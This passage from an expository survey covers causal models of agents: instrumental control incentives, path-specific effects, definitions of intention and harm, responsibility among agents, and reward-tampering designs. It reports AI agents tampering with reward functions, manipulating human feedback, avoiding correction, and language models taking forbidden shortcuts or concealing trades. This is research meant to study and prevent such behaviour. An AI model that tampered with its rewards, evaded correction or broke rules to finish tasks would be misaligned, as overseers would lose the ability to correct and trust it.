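| Dog's bite, explosion | no | no, not on the pressing |

The ICIs in the first two rows differ because Billy's rock can still replace Suzy's, whereas Supervisor has already held back.

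### A failed attempt

All of these models have only one setting. When there are several, the ICI averages over them, while an actual cause belongs to a single run. Suppose an agent can send a message, which arrives only if the network is working:

- D has no equation yet. It is 1 if the agent sends the message.
- E is 1 with probability 0.9. The network is working.
- X = D ∧ E. The message arrives.
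- U = X

Sending the message gives an expected utility of 0.9, and not sending it gives 0. If the agent sent the message but X, the message's arrival, had the value it would have had without sending, utility would always be 0. Since this differs from 0.9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on X.

On one run in ten, the network is down and the message does not arrive. Setting D to 0 on such a run does not change the outcome, so there is no active route and the decision caused neither success nor failure. The ICI still exists because it depends on what the agent could expect when it decided.

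The result is different if the agent checks the network first. Everitt and colleagues define an ICI relative to the agent's observations, so there is an ICI when the agent sees that the network is working, but none when it sees that the network is down. The earlier definition by Carey and colleagues requires a difference for at least one observation with positive probability, so the model as a whole has a control incentive on the message's arrival.

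Averaging can also hide actual causes. Suppose an agent bets on a fair coin, winning is worth 1, and betting on heads is worth an extra 0.1. Heads is the optimal bet, with an expected utility of 0.6. Betting on tails would have reversed the result of every run. Substituting these reversed results while keeping the 0.1 for betting on heads leaves the expected utility at 0.6, because the agent still wins half the time, so there is no ICI on winning. Yet on every run where the coin lands heads, the agent wins because it bet on heads.

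Dawid's machine ignores the bets, so the bet never causes a win, and again there is no ICI on winning. Not knowing whether a coin or a machine decided the result affects our verdict on what caused a particular win, but not on the agent's incentive.

The two definitions can also disagree when an agent acts suboptimally. If Trainee does not fire, Supervisor shoots Victim, so the route through Supervisor is active and the route through the bullet is not. Trainee still has an ICI on the bullet, because we calculate the ICI from what an optimal agent would do.

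### How the two uses differ

| | Active-route test | ICI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | one run | an average over the settings compatible with the agent's observations |
| Decision | whatever the agent actually did | what an optimal policy prescribes |
| Change | we change the candidate cause and freeze variables on other routes | we keep the decision and change one intermediate variable |
| Unit of analysis | one route at a time | all routes through a variable together |
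| Outcome | any event in the model | the agent's total utility |
| Added variables | can reverse the verdict | leave the existing ICIs unchanged if all the original conditionals still hold |

Both definitions require the equations, and the ICI also requires probabilities. If the graph has no route from the decision through X to utility, there can be neither an active route through X nor an ICI on X. If it has such a route, some equations give us both. For example, suppose the decision can be 0 or 1 and every other variable with parents is the sum of its parents. Then choosing 1 is optimal, every route from the decision to utility is active, and there is an ICI on every variable along the way. A designer who knows only the graph therefore cannot tell whether there would be an incentive without an actual cause, or the reverse.

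### Path-specific effects

Both definitions are meant to isolate part of what a cause does. Mediation analysis, the study of how causes produce their effects through intermediate variables, has a general notion for this, the *path-specific effect*. It is the effect that a change in the cause would have if only certain paths transmitted it. In a standard example from Hesslow, birth-control pills raise the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood, but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor.

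Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave a formal definition. He observed that we can isolate a direct effect by fixing the intermediate variables, but we cannot isolate an indirect effect in this way, because fixing variables never blocks a single arrow. Hitchcock ran into the same obstacle with "Boulder" in the same year, and each of them thanks the other for comments. Hitchcock accepted the limit, whereas Pearl replaced "variable fixing" with "path switching", which works as follows:

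1. Choose a reference value x* for the cause X, an alternative value x, and the arrows whose effect we want to isolate.
2. In each equation, find the parents whose arrows we did not choose.
3. Replace these parents with the values they would have if X were x*.
4. In the modified model, change X from x* to x. The resulting change in the outcome is the path-specific effect.

To isolate the path through ducking in "Boulder", we take F = 1 as the reference and F = 0 as the alternative. The direct arrow from F to S is not on this path, so we hold F at 1 in the equation S = ¬F ∨ K, which leaves S = K. Changing F from 1 to 0 elsewhere then changes both K and S from 1 to 0. The path-specific effect on survival is −1, although the total effect of F on survival is zero.

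Path switching can describe practical options that fixing variables cannot. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work without this side effect. Giving everyone the same dose of aspirin would not answer the question, since some patients have headaches for other reasons. The manufacturer needs to know what would happen if each patient took the drug with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

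### Adding variables or changing arrows

Pearl noted that one could represent such options by adding variables to the model, but he considered this unnatural and unnecessary. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this alternative with an expanded graph where, under certain conditions, the results of ordinary interventions equal nested counterfactuals in the original graph. But the new interventions may have no clear meaning in practice, much like setting M separately from the fall in the "Boulder" example.

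*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) instead interprets nested counterfactuals as interventions on arrows. In an *edge intervention*, arrows out of the same variable can carry different values. For the ICI in "Boulder", the arrow from F to S carries 1 and the arrow from F to K carries 0.

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) finds "subtle but irreconcilable differences" between actual causality and causal effects, even when both concern a single observed situation. However, it defines effects in a different framework, and Pearl's path-specific effects are closer to the active-route test. If the cause's actual value is the reference, the active-route test and the path-specific calculation both keep variables on other routes at their actual values. They can differ only if an arrow connects two variables on the route but bypasses a variable between them, as the arrow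 from F to S bypasses the ducking. The active-route test passes the changed value along such an arrow, while the path-specific calculation passes the actual value. If the route has no such arrow, it is active exactly when some change to the cause has a nonzero effect along it.

This also explains the result for Suzy. An ICI on her rock's hit combines the effects along every route through the hit, and these effects cancel. If we include only the arrows from her throw to her hit and from her hit to the bottle, the path-specific effect of removing her throw is −1, which agrees with the active-route test.

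### Which change we consider

A path-specific effect depends on the direction of the change. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* distinguishes two indirect effects. The *sufficient* indirect effect starts from the situation without the cause and adds only what the cause would do along the indirect path. The *necessary* indirect effect starts from the situation with the cause and removes only what it does along that path. An ICI concerns the necessary effect, with the optimal decision as the cause.

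In "Boulder", we can use these effects to divide up the gain from releasing the boulder:

| Effect on utility | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1.1 − 1 | 0.1 |
| Sufficient direct effect (release without ducking) | 0.1 − 1 | −0.9 |
| Necessary indirect effect (through ducking) | 1.1 − 0.1 | 1 |
| Sufficient indirect effect (ducking without release) | 1 − 1 | 0 |

The second and third rows always add up to the first, and here −0.9 + 1 = 0.1. Releasing the boulder lowers the agent's utility by 0.9 if the hiker does not duck. His ducking adds 1, but it would add nothing if no boulder fell. The agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the hiker's ducking, a protective response that matters only because of the agent's own decision.

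Weinberger regards path-specific effects as causal tendencies rather than actual causes, because we can calculate them from the equations whether or not the events occur. In the failed-message example, sending a message tends to make it arrive, which is enough for an ICI. But on the run where the network is down, the message doesn't arrive, so the decision can't have caused its arrival.

### What data can reveal

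We can sometimes estimate a path-specific effect without knowing the equations. Pearl showed that this works for an average indirect effect if the background variables are independent, as they are in a SCIM, and a single intermediate variable carries the effect. We take the average utility under the chosen decision for each value of that variable, and weight it by how often that value would occur under the alternative.

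For the coin, betting on heads gives 1.1 after a win and 0.1 after a loss. A bet on tails would win half the time, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.6, which equals the actual expected utility. The machine gives the same probabilities and therefore the same result, so the two models agree about the ICI.

This calculation requires data on every relevant combination of variable values. In "Boulder", the hiker always ducks when the boulder falls, so we would never observe whether he survives if it falls and he doesn't duck. We would have to intervene on his behavior or know the equation for his survival.

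Effects along more selectively chosen paths can be impossible to estimate even with plenty of data. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) attributes this to a *recanting witness*, a variable that would need one value for the paths we chose and another for the paths we left out. Suzy's hit is an example. To isolate its direct effect on the bottle, we have to treat it as a miss along the arrow to the bottle but still as a hit along the arrow to Billy's rock.

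Estimating path-specific effects usually also requires *cross-world independence*, an assumption about how outcomes under one decision relate to intermediate values under another. No experiment can test this assumption directly, because no one can observe the same case under both decisions. Lai, Yu and Huang (2025) call it demanding and look for ways to relax it in *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects*.

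## Intention and actual causation in influence diagrams

An ICI on a variable shows that an optimal agent's utility depends on what its decision does to that variable, but not that the agent acted with the *intention* of producing that effect. Researchers have defined intention twice using structural equations and utilities, and both definitions develop the same idea. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

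### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, express this idea in terms of expected utility. To find out what an agent intended to affect by doing a, we compare a with an alternative, a′:

1. Calculate the expected utility of a.
2. Choose a set of variables, and calculate the expected utility of a′ if these variables took the values that a would have given them.
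3. Check whether a′ is now at least as good as a, and whether a smaller set would have been enough.

If a′ is now at least as good and no smaller set would have been enough, the agent intended to affect every variable in the set.

The definition needs sets because an agent can have several reasons for the same action. Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were sure to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Only a guarantee of both deaths would remove his reason to plant it, so he intended both. If he wanted only Rufus dead, a guarantee of Rufus's death would remove his reason, and Sibella's death would be a side effect.

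Whether an agent intended an outcome can depend on which alternative the action is compared with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, instead of one that pays the same and pleases his parents. Compared with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intended only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the modeler choose a *reference set* of alternatives.

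An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it actually takes. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails, the surgeon did not intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends to *bring about* the best value it considered possible.

Ward and colleagues find two faults in this last step. An agent can count as intending an outcome that it cannot influence, and as not intending the outcome that was its reason for acting. Their example is a content recommender that can show comedy, drama or something addictive. A user watches addictive content and whatever matches her taste. Sometimes, however, she falls asleep with the app running, which is even better for the algorithm. Suppose the three states below are equally likely:

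| User | Utility of addictive content | Utility of always showing comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers comedy | 1 | 1 |
| Prefers drama | 1 | 0 |
| Falls asleep | 2 | 2 |

Showing addictive content has an expected utility of 4/3, compared with 1 for always showing comedy. The algorithm intends to affect what the user does, and the best thing she might do is fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm therefore intends to bring about her falling asleep, even though it cannot influence whether she does. Under the same definition, it does not intend her to watch while awake.

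### Ward and colleagues' definition

Ward and colleagues avoid both faults by guaranteeing outcomes only in particular settings. An agent that follows policy π *intentionally causes* the outcome of a variable O in setting e if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a set of variables that includes O and, for each variable in it, a set of settings in which we guarantee its outcome. The settings for O include e.
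2. For some alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂ with these outcomes guaranteed]. To guarantee an outcome, we give the variable the value it would have had under π.
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

In the recommender, let π be the policy of showing addictive content and π̂ the policy of always showing comedy. We need a guarantee only in the setting where the user prefers drama. If we guarantee that she watches there, π̂ also gets 4/3, so the algorithm intentionally causes her to watch in that setting. If π̂ is instead always showing drama, the same reasoning applies to the setting where she prefers comedy. Whichever π̂ we choose, the algorithm does not intend her to fall asleep, because she does that under every policy.

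The definition also separates goals from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. The payment is worth 10 to him, the garage is worth 1, and he does not care about the car. Burning the garage gains him 9, and leaving it alone gains him 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would gain him 10, so he would not burn it. He therefore intends to cause the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still gain him 0, so he would still burn it. He therefore does not intend to destroy the car.

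The equations here represent what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example, a man on his way to kill his uncle is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In the man's own model, the pedestrian and his uncle are two different people, so he did not intentionally kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive (ICI) is also sound and complete for intention. A variable passes the test if a path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node.

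### The theorem about actual causation

Actual causation enters influence diagrams with another of Ward and colleagues' theorems: if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. They use Halpern's 2015 definition, which lets us freeze any variables at their actual values. Their proof checks its three conditions:

1. The decision and the outcome both occur in the setting.
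2. If we freeze nothing and switch to the decision that the alternative policy would have made, the outcome changes. Otherwise we would not have needed to guarantee it in this setting, and the third condition for intention would have excluded the setting.
3. The decision is a single event, so the cause has no unnecessary parts.

Because the second step holds no variables fixed, it amounts to the but-for test. Ward and colleagues also derive the corollary that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under every policy. By this reasoning, preemption never arises, since the outcome would then have occurred anyway.

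In "Backup", for example, Trainee's utility is V + 0.1T, where V is 1 if Victim dies and 0.1T is a bonus for firing. To treat the bonus as an outcome, we can add a variable for the payment. In "Boulder", the agent gets 1 if the hiker survives and 0.1 for clearing the boulder away. Again, we can add a variable for the clearance.

| | "Backup" | "Boulder" |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the chosen decision | 1.1 | 1.1 |
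| Utility of the alternative | 1 | 1 |
| Alternative, with the death or the ducking guaranteed | 1 | 1 |
| Alternative, with the payment or the clearance guaranteed | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Trainee's shot is an actual cause of the death, but he intends only the payment. Guaranteeing the death would give him no reason not to shoot, because Supervisor already guarantees it. He does not intend the bullet's flight either, although he has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on it.

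Similarly, the agent in "Boulder" has an ICI on the hiker's ducking but does not intend it. For the ICI, we keep the boulder falling and remove the ducking, which lowers the agent's utility by 1. For intention, we keep the boulder in place and add the ducking, which does not raise its utility. These two calculations give the necessary and sufficient indirect effects that Weinberger distinguishes.

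### A gap in the proof

The second step of the proof is valid if the agent's reason consists of a single outcome. If we have to guarantee several outcomes together, however, guaranteeing one of them can disable the backup for another. Suppose Trainee gets no bonus but loses 0.1 if Supervisor has to fire, so that U = V − 0.1S. If he fires, his utility is 1. If he does not, it depends on what we guarantee:

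| Guaranteed outcomes | Supervisor fires? | Victim dies? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| The death | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| Supervisor's inaction | no | no | 0 |
| Both | no | yes | 1 |

For Trainee, holding his fire is as good as firing only if we guarantee both outcomes. He therefore intentionally causes both, including a death that would have occurred whether or not he fired, which makes this case a counterexample to the corollary.

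The theorem still holds, but with a different proof, in which we freeze the other guaranteed variables at their actual values. The outcome must then change with the decision, or guaranteeing that outcome would have been unnecessary. In this example we freeze Supervisor's inaction, as in the active-route test. So when an agent acts for several reasons at once, the theorem requires actual causation, not just but-for dependence.

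### Is it a fault that Trainee does not intend the death?

With the bonus, the verdict is right if the question is only whether Victim's death gives Trainee a reason to fire rather than hold back. It doesn't, because Trainee is certain that Victim will die either way. But most people would say that someone who wants a man dead and shoots him intends to kill him. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the shooter need not count as intending the death if he is certain that someone else would otherwise have killed the man.

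The verdict also depends on small details of the story. In one version, Trainee gets a bonus for firing, and in another he loses something if Supervisor fires. In both, firing leaves Trainee 0.1 better off and Victim dies whether or not he fires, but he counts as intending the death only in the second.

Uncertainty about the backup helps only in part. If Supervisor's gun works with probability 0.8 and Trainee gets the bonus, his utility is 1.1 if he fires and 0.8 on average if he does not. To make holding back as good as firing, we have to guarantee both the payment and the death in the setting where the gun is broken. He therefore intentionally causes the death if the gun is broken, but not if it works. As with the but-for test, we would have to inspect Supervisor's gun, this time to find out what Trainee meant to do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition avoids this problem because it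 applies to all the settings together.

We could repair the definition by treating Supervisor's inaction as fixed before comparing Trainee's options. Holding back would then be worth 0, and we would have to guarantee both the death and the payment to raise its value to 1.1, so Trainee would intend both. If he cared only about the payment, guaranteeing the payment would still be enough. But the repaired definition would no longer explain his choice, because he knew that Supervisor would fire if he didn't.

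In a similar story from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that if Jones is certain of this, he intends to kill Smith but his degree of *blameworthiness* for the death is 0. They define blameworthiness as how much an action raised the probability of an outcome compared with an alternative, reduced if the alternative would have been burdensome. By this measure, Trainee's blameworthiness is 0 if Supervisor's gun is sure to work, and 0.2 if it works with probability 0.8.

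Whether Jones intends the death under their definition depends on what else he wants. If he cares only about the death, he would do just as well not to poison Smith, so he intends nothing. If he would rather not have to shoot anyone, he intends the death for the same reason Trainee does in the version with the penalty.

The verdict on "Boulder" is easier to accept. A driver who pulls out into traffic may rely on another driver braking without intending that he brake. Likewise, the ducking is a condition that makes the plan worthwhile, not a reason for the plan. A safety engineer would still want to know that the agent relies on the ducking, which the ICI shows.

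### Means, ends and the choice of variables

Both definitions can also fail to count an agent's final goal as intended. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a student assigns a utility of −1 to studying, 10 to good grades, and 10 to the job that good grades will get her, so studying has a total utility of 19. If she is guaranteed the grades, she also gets the job, and not studying has a utility of 20. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to make not studying the better choice, so the job does not count as intended, even though she values it as much as the grades.

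They solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and assigning the value of 10 to that instead of to the grades. We can then guarantee the accomplishment and the job without the grades. Guaranteeing only one of them is not enough, so she intends both. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same minimality condition and needs the same addition.

Adding variables can also change whether harm to others counts as intended. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If the model has a variable only for the death, and the death stops the trolley, that person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the second model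 appropriate for someone who cannot imagine a collision that the man survives.

### Testing for intention

To apply these definitions directly, we need to know the agent's beliefs and utility. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioral version, in which an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make the agent change its policy. The minimality conditions still apply. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and does not keep its original policy when another is equally good.

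The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing what π would have produced does not change π's utility. An optimal agent switches if the guarantee makes another policy better than π, and the assumption about ties ensures that it also switches if the guarantee makes another policy as good as π.

Ward and colleagues first applied this test to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. Some agents had been trained only on levels with the coin at the right end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of one of these agents, it still ran to the end, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

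Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When asked whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get help. When they instructed it to make the user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user said the word, but not when the user said "apple".

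Another case was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user claimed to know already how to make it. On a naive reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations: naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognize what the text was, or it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Changing a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also change what the model believes or wants, although the test assumes that it does not.

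More recent experiments vary what an action would achieve. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. When the instructions permitted the shortcut, the models took it 7.6 percentage points more often if it helped with the task than if it did not. Making a shortcut useless differs slightly from guaranteeing the outcome, but both remove the shortcut's contribution to success. The result is therefore evidence that models sometimes took the shortcut in order to complete the task.

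When the shortcut was forbidden, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs, and blocking the official route raised that to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that they measured behavior rather than underlying goals, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

Intention matters particularly for deception because, on many definitions, a false statement is deceptive only if the speaker means to mislead. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition because researchers have not settled whether the concept is useful for language models. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) illustrates what this omission can miss with a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and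 another to decide whether to admit it. The system trades and conceals the trade a quarter of the time, but nothing in it selects the concealment for its effect.

Shkolnikov proposes comparing a model's preference for denying a trade that took place, which protects the profit, with its preference for admitting to a trade that never happened, which gains nothing. If the model favors only the false denial, the benefit of misleading is probably part of the reason. In experiments with two families of open-weight models, some deceptive-looking behavior arose without the benefit of misleading playing a part, but in other cases what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for deceiving. Shkolnikov adds that such evidence would not show where the goal came from. For example, GPT-4's goal in the "banana" test came from the prompt. Ward and colleagues' definition does not depend on the source.

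The definition also seems to require an agent that can foresee consequences. "Model-free" reinforcement learning produces agents that learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what those actions will do. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such agents can still intend outcomes, and suggests a test based on whether an outcome would bring less reward than the agent expected.

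*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead treats intention as a matter of degree. It first measures an agent's *agency* over an outcome, which is the probability of the outcome when the agent does its best to achieve it minus the probability when the agent does its best to avoid it. An "intention quotient" then measures how strongly the agent's behavior suggests it was aiming at the outcome. In "Backup", Trainee's agency over the death is 0 because the backup is sure to work, so this approach also has trouble with such cases.

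### Harm

Formal accounts of harm use the actual values more directly, because a person can be harmed without anyone intending it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm is how much better off the person would have been.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. If a patient's response to treatment is independent of whether she would have recovered without it, the results are:

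| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Survives, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Dies, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0 | 0.1 |

Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which is how much each raises the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two. To make the agent prefer the first, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from its utility, where λ measures its aversion to harm.

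We cannot separate benefit from harm in this way using records of how many patients survive under each treatment, because we never see the same patient both treated and untreated. The calculation requires the equations, so Dawid's objection to them applies here too.

The basic version of this definition uses but-for dependence, so it has the usual problem with preemption. If the default is not to shoot, the definition implies that Trainee does not harm Victim, because Victim would have died anyway. Richens and colleagues noticed that the puzzles in the philosophical literature on harm match those about actual causation, and they give a path-dependent version of the definition for such cases.

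Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead build on Halpern's 2015 definition. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's actual outcome is worse than a *default utility*.
2. The event, rather than some alternative event, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

It harms the person *strictly* if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse. Trainee strictly harms Victim, because death is worse than the default of staying alive, and Victim survives without the shot if we hold Supervisor's inaction fixed. If Trainee had not shot, Victim would in fact still have died, which is no worse.

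The default utility distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he would have been, but Batman has not harmed him unless Robin was entitled to expect the clubs. The equations are the same whether or not Robin was entitled to expect them. People can disagree about the default, as they can about Hitchcock's default values, and Beckers and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the source of the disagreement explicit.

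In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the other car and injured him more severely. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. If we remove the swerve but hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the other car, Bob is unhurt. The swerve therefore harmed him, but not strictly, because without the swerve, and with nothing held fixed, his utility would have been 0.

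Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered to safety. If he is right and we add this option to the model, the swerve strictly harmed him. The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about which options the car had, but it does not settle the dispute.

Beckers and colleagues object to Richens and colleagues' use of a default action. Under that approach, if prescribing the standard medicine is the default action, a doctor who prescribes it does no harm even when the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. They also argue that choosing which paths to count gives a modeler too much freedom to get the desired result. Their own definition leaves the modeler similar freedom in choosing the variables and default utility.

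### Responsibility among several agents

When there are several agents, holding one agent's action fixed at what it actually did can conflict with how that agent chooses. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study models in which several agents, each with limited information, act over a series of steps. They write every state, observation and action as a structural equation so that they can apply definitions of actual causation to a single run.

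In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or his wine. An assassin sees which drink has the antidote and poisons the other. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poison fixed in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives. The bodyguard's choice is therefore a cause of the death under both Halpern's definition and the active-route test. Triantafyllou and colleagues reject this conclusion because the assassin would have poisoned the other drink whichever one the bodyguard chose.

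Their own definition starts with a smallest set of actions that we would have to control to change the outcome. An action in this set is a cause if its agent would still have had the same information when it acted. The other actions are only conditions that we hold fixed. In the antidote example, controlling the assassin is enough, so only the poisoning is a cause. In "Backup", we have to stop Trainee from firing and Supervisor from responding. Supervisor would have had different information, so her inaction is only a condition, and Trainee's shot is the cause.

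Triantafyllou and colleagues also revise Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink, and would have poisoned it a minute later if he had not done so already. On the older definition, his responsibility for the death is 1/2, because preventing it requires controlling two actions. Without the planned second attempt, his responsibility would be 1. An agent could therefore reduce its responsibility by being more determined to do harm. The revised measure does not count an agent's own backup actions, so the assassin's responsibility is 1 in both cases. Trainee's responsibility is still 1/2, because his backup was someone else.

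They simulated the card game Goofspiel to see how much the definitions differ in practice. In one version with 12 actions per game, Halpern's definition counted at least two actions as parts of causes in most games even though the players would have had different information. Correcting for this and for unnecessary conditions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the measure. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) later used tree search to find the causes more efficiently.

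Dawid's objection also applies to verdicts about responsibility when chance affects the game or the players' choices. Triantafyllou and colleagues chose one class of equations for their experiments because it rules out certain counterintuitive answers. The game's probabilities did not require that choice.

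## Reward tampering, path-specific objectives and shutdown

Definitions of intention, harm and responsibility apply to an agent's behavior under a given objective. Designers can also use causal influence diagrams when choosing the objective. If a diagram has a path from the agent's decision through a sensitive variable to its utility, they can look for another objective whose diagram lacks that path. Researchers have tried this on agents that might tamper with their own rewards, manipulate people or resist shutdown.

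### Routes to the reward function

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), an agent takes a series of actions and receives a numerical reward at each step. Training favors whatever behavior earns the most reward in total. A computer program usually assigns the rewards, so an agent might find a way to change the program instead of doing its task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, represent this possibility in a diagram. Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the state of the world that follows, Θ₂ the reward function in force by then, and R₂ the reward. Two routes lead from the action to the reward:

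- A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The agent changes the world, and the reward function scores the result.
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. The agent changes the reward function.

Because of the second route, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the reward function.

Many systems train the reward function on feedback from people. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents this feedback as a node that depends on the agent's earlier actions and helps determine later rewards. The graph therefore admits an ICI on the feedback as well. An agent might gain by influencing what people say about its work instead of improving the work.

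Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate both problems with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. The reward function has one weight for rocks and one for diamonds, and the agent can switch each between −1 and 1 by stepping on a particular square. The initial weights mistakenly reward rocks instead of diamonds, but the user, who stands on another square, corrects them if the agent passes. An agent that simply maximizes its reward sets both weights to 1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

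### Designs that remove the route

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one solution, in which the agent predicts the results of each plan and scores them with its *current* reward function. This removes the arrow from Θ₂ to the rewards the agent tries to maximize, so changing the reward function no longer directly raises a plan's score.

However, a longer route can remain. If the reward function changes, the agent's later actions will serve the new one. If the agent takes this into account when planning, the diagram includes the route A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where the current function still determines R₃. The agent then has an incentive to preserve its reward function so that its later actions serve its present goal. On the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks.

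Designers can cut this route too by having the agent plan as if it would always follow its current reward function. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out. On the grid, it walks past the user, who corrects the weights, and it collects diamonds. Which version is better depends on whether designers worry more about accidental changes to the reward function or about being unable to correct it.

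Another approach makes the agent's utility depend on something the agent cannot influence. In *direct learning*, utility depends on what the user really wants, and feedback is only evidence about that. Every causal path from feedback to utility then runs through the agent's own later actions, so the agent can gain from influencing the feedback only by making it more informative. More informative feedback is usually desirable, but an agent might get it by forcefully interrogating the user. The agent also needs correct assumptions about how feedback relates to what people want. If they are wrong, it may dismiss a correction it should accept.

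The agent could instead predict which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximize that function. Designers then do not have to specify how feedback relates to people's wishes, but the agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the safe policy.

| Objective | Remaining incentive | What the agent does on the grid |
|---|---|---|
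| Total reward | to change the reward function and avoid correction | sets both weights to 1 and collects everything |
| Current reward function, anticipating changes | to preserve the reward function | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | none on the reward function | passes the user and collects diamonds |
| What the user really wants | to get more informative feedback | goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
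| Reward function under a safe policy | to learn what that function would be | collects diamonds |

The fourth row assumes that the agent knows it can trust the user, and the last assumes that the safe policy is to visit the user and stay there.

These results depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagrams. For example, both versions of the current-reward design assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other systems can read the reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

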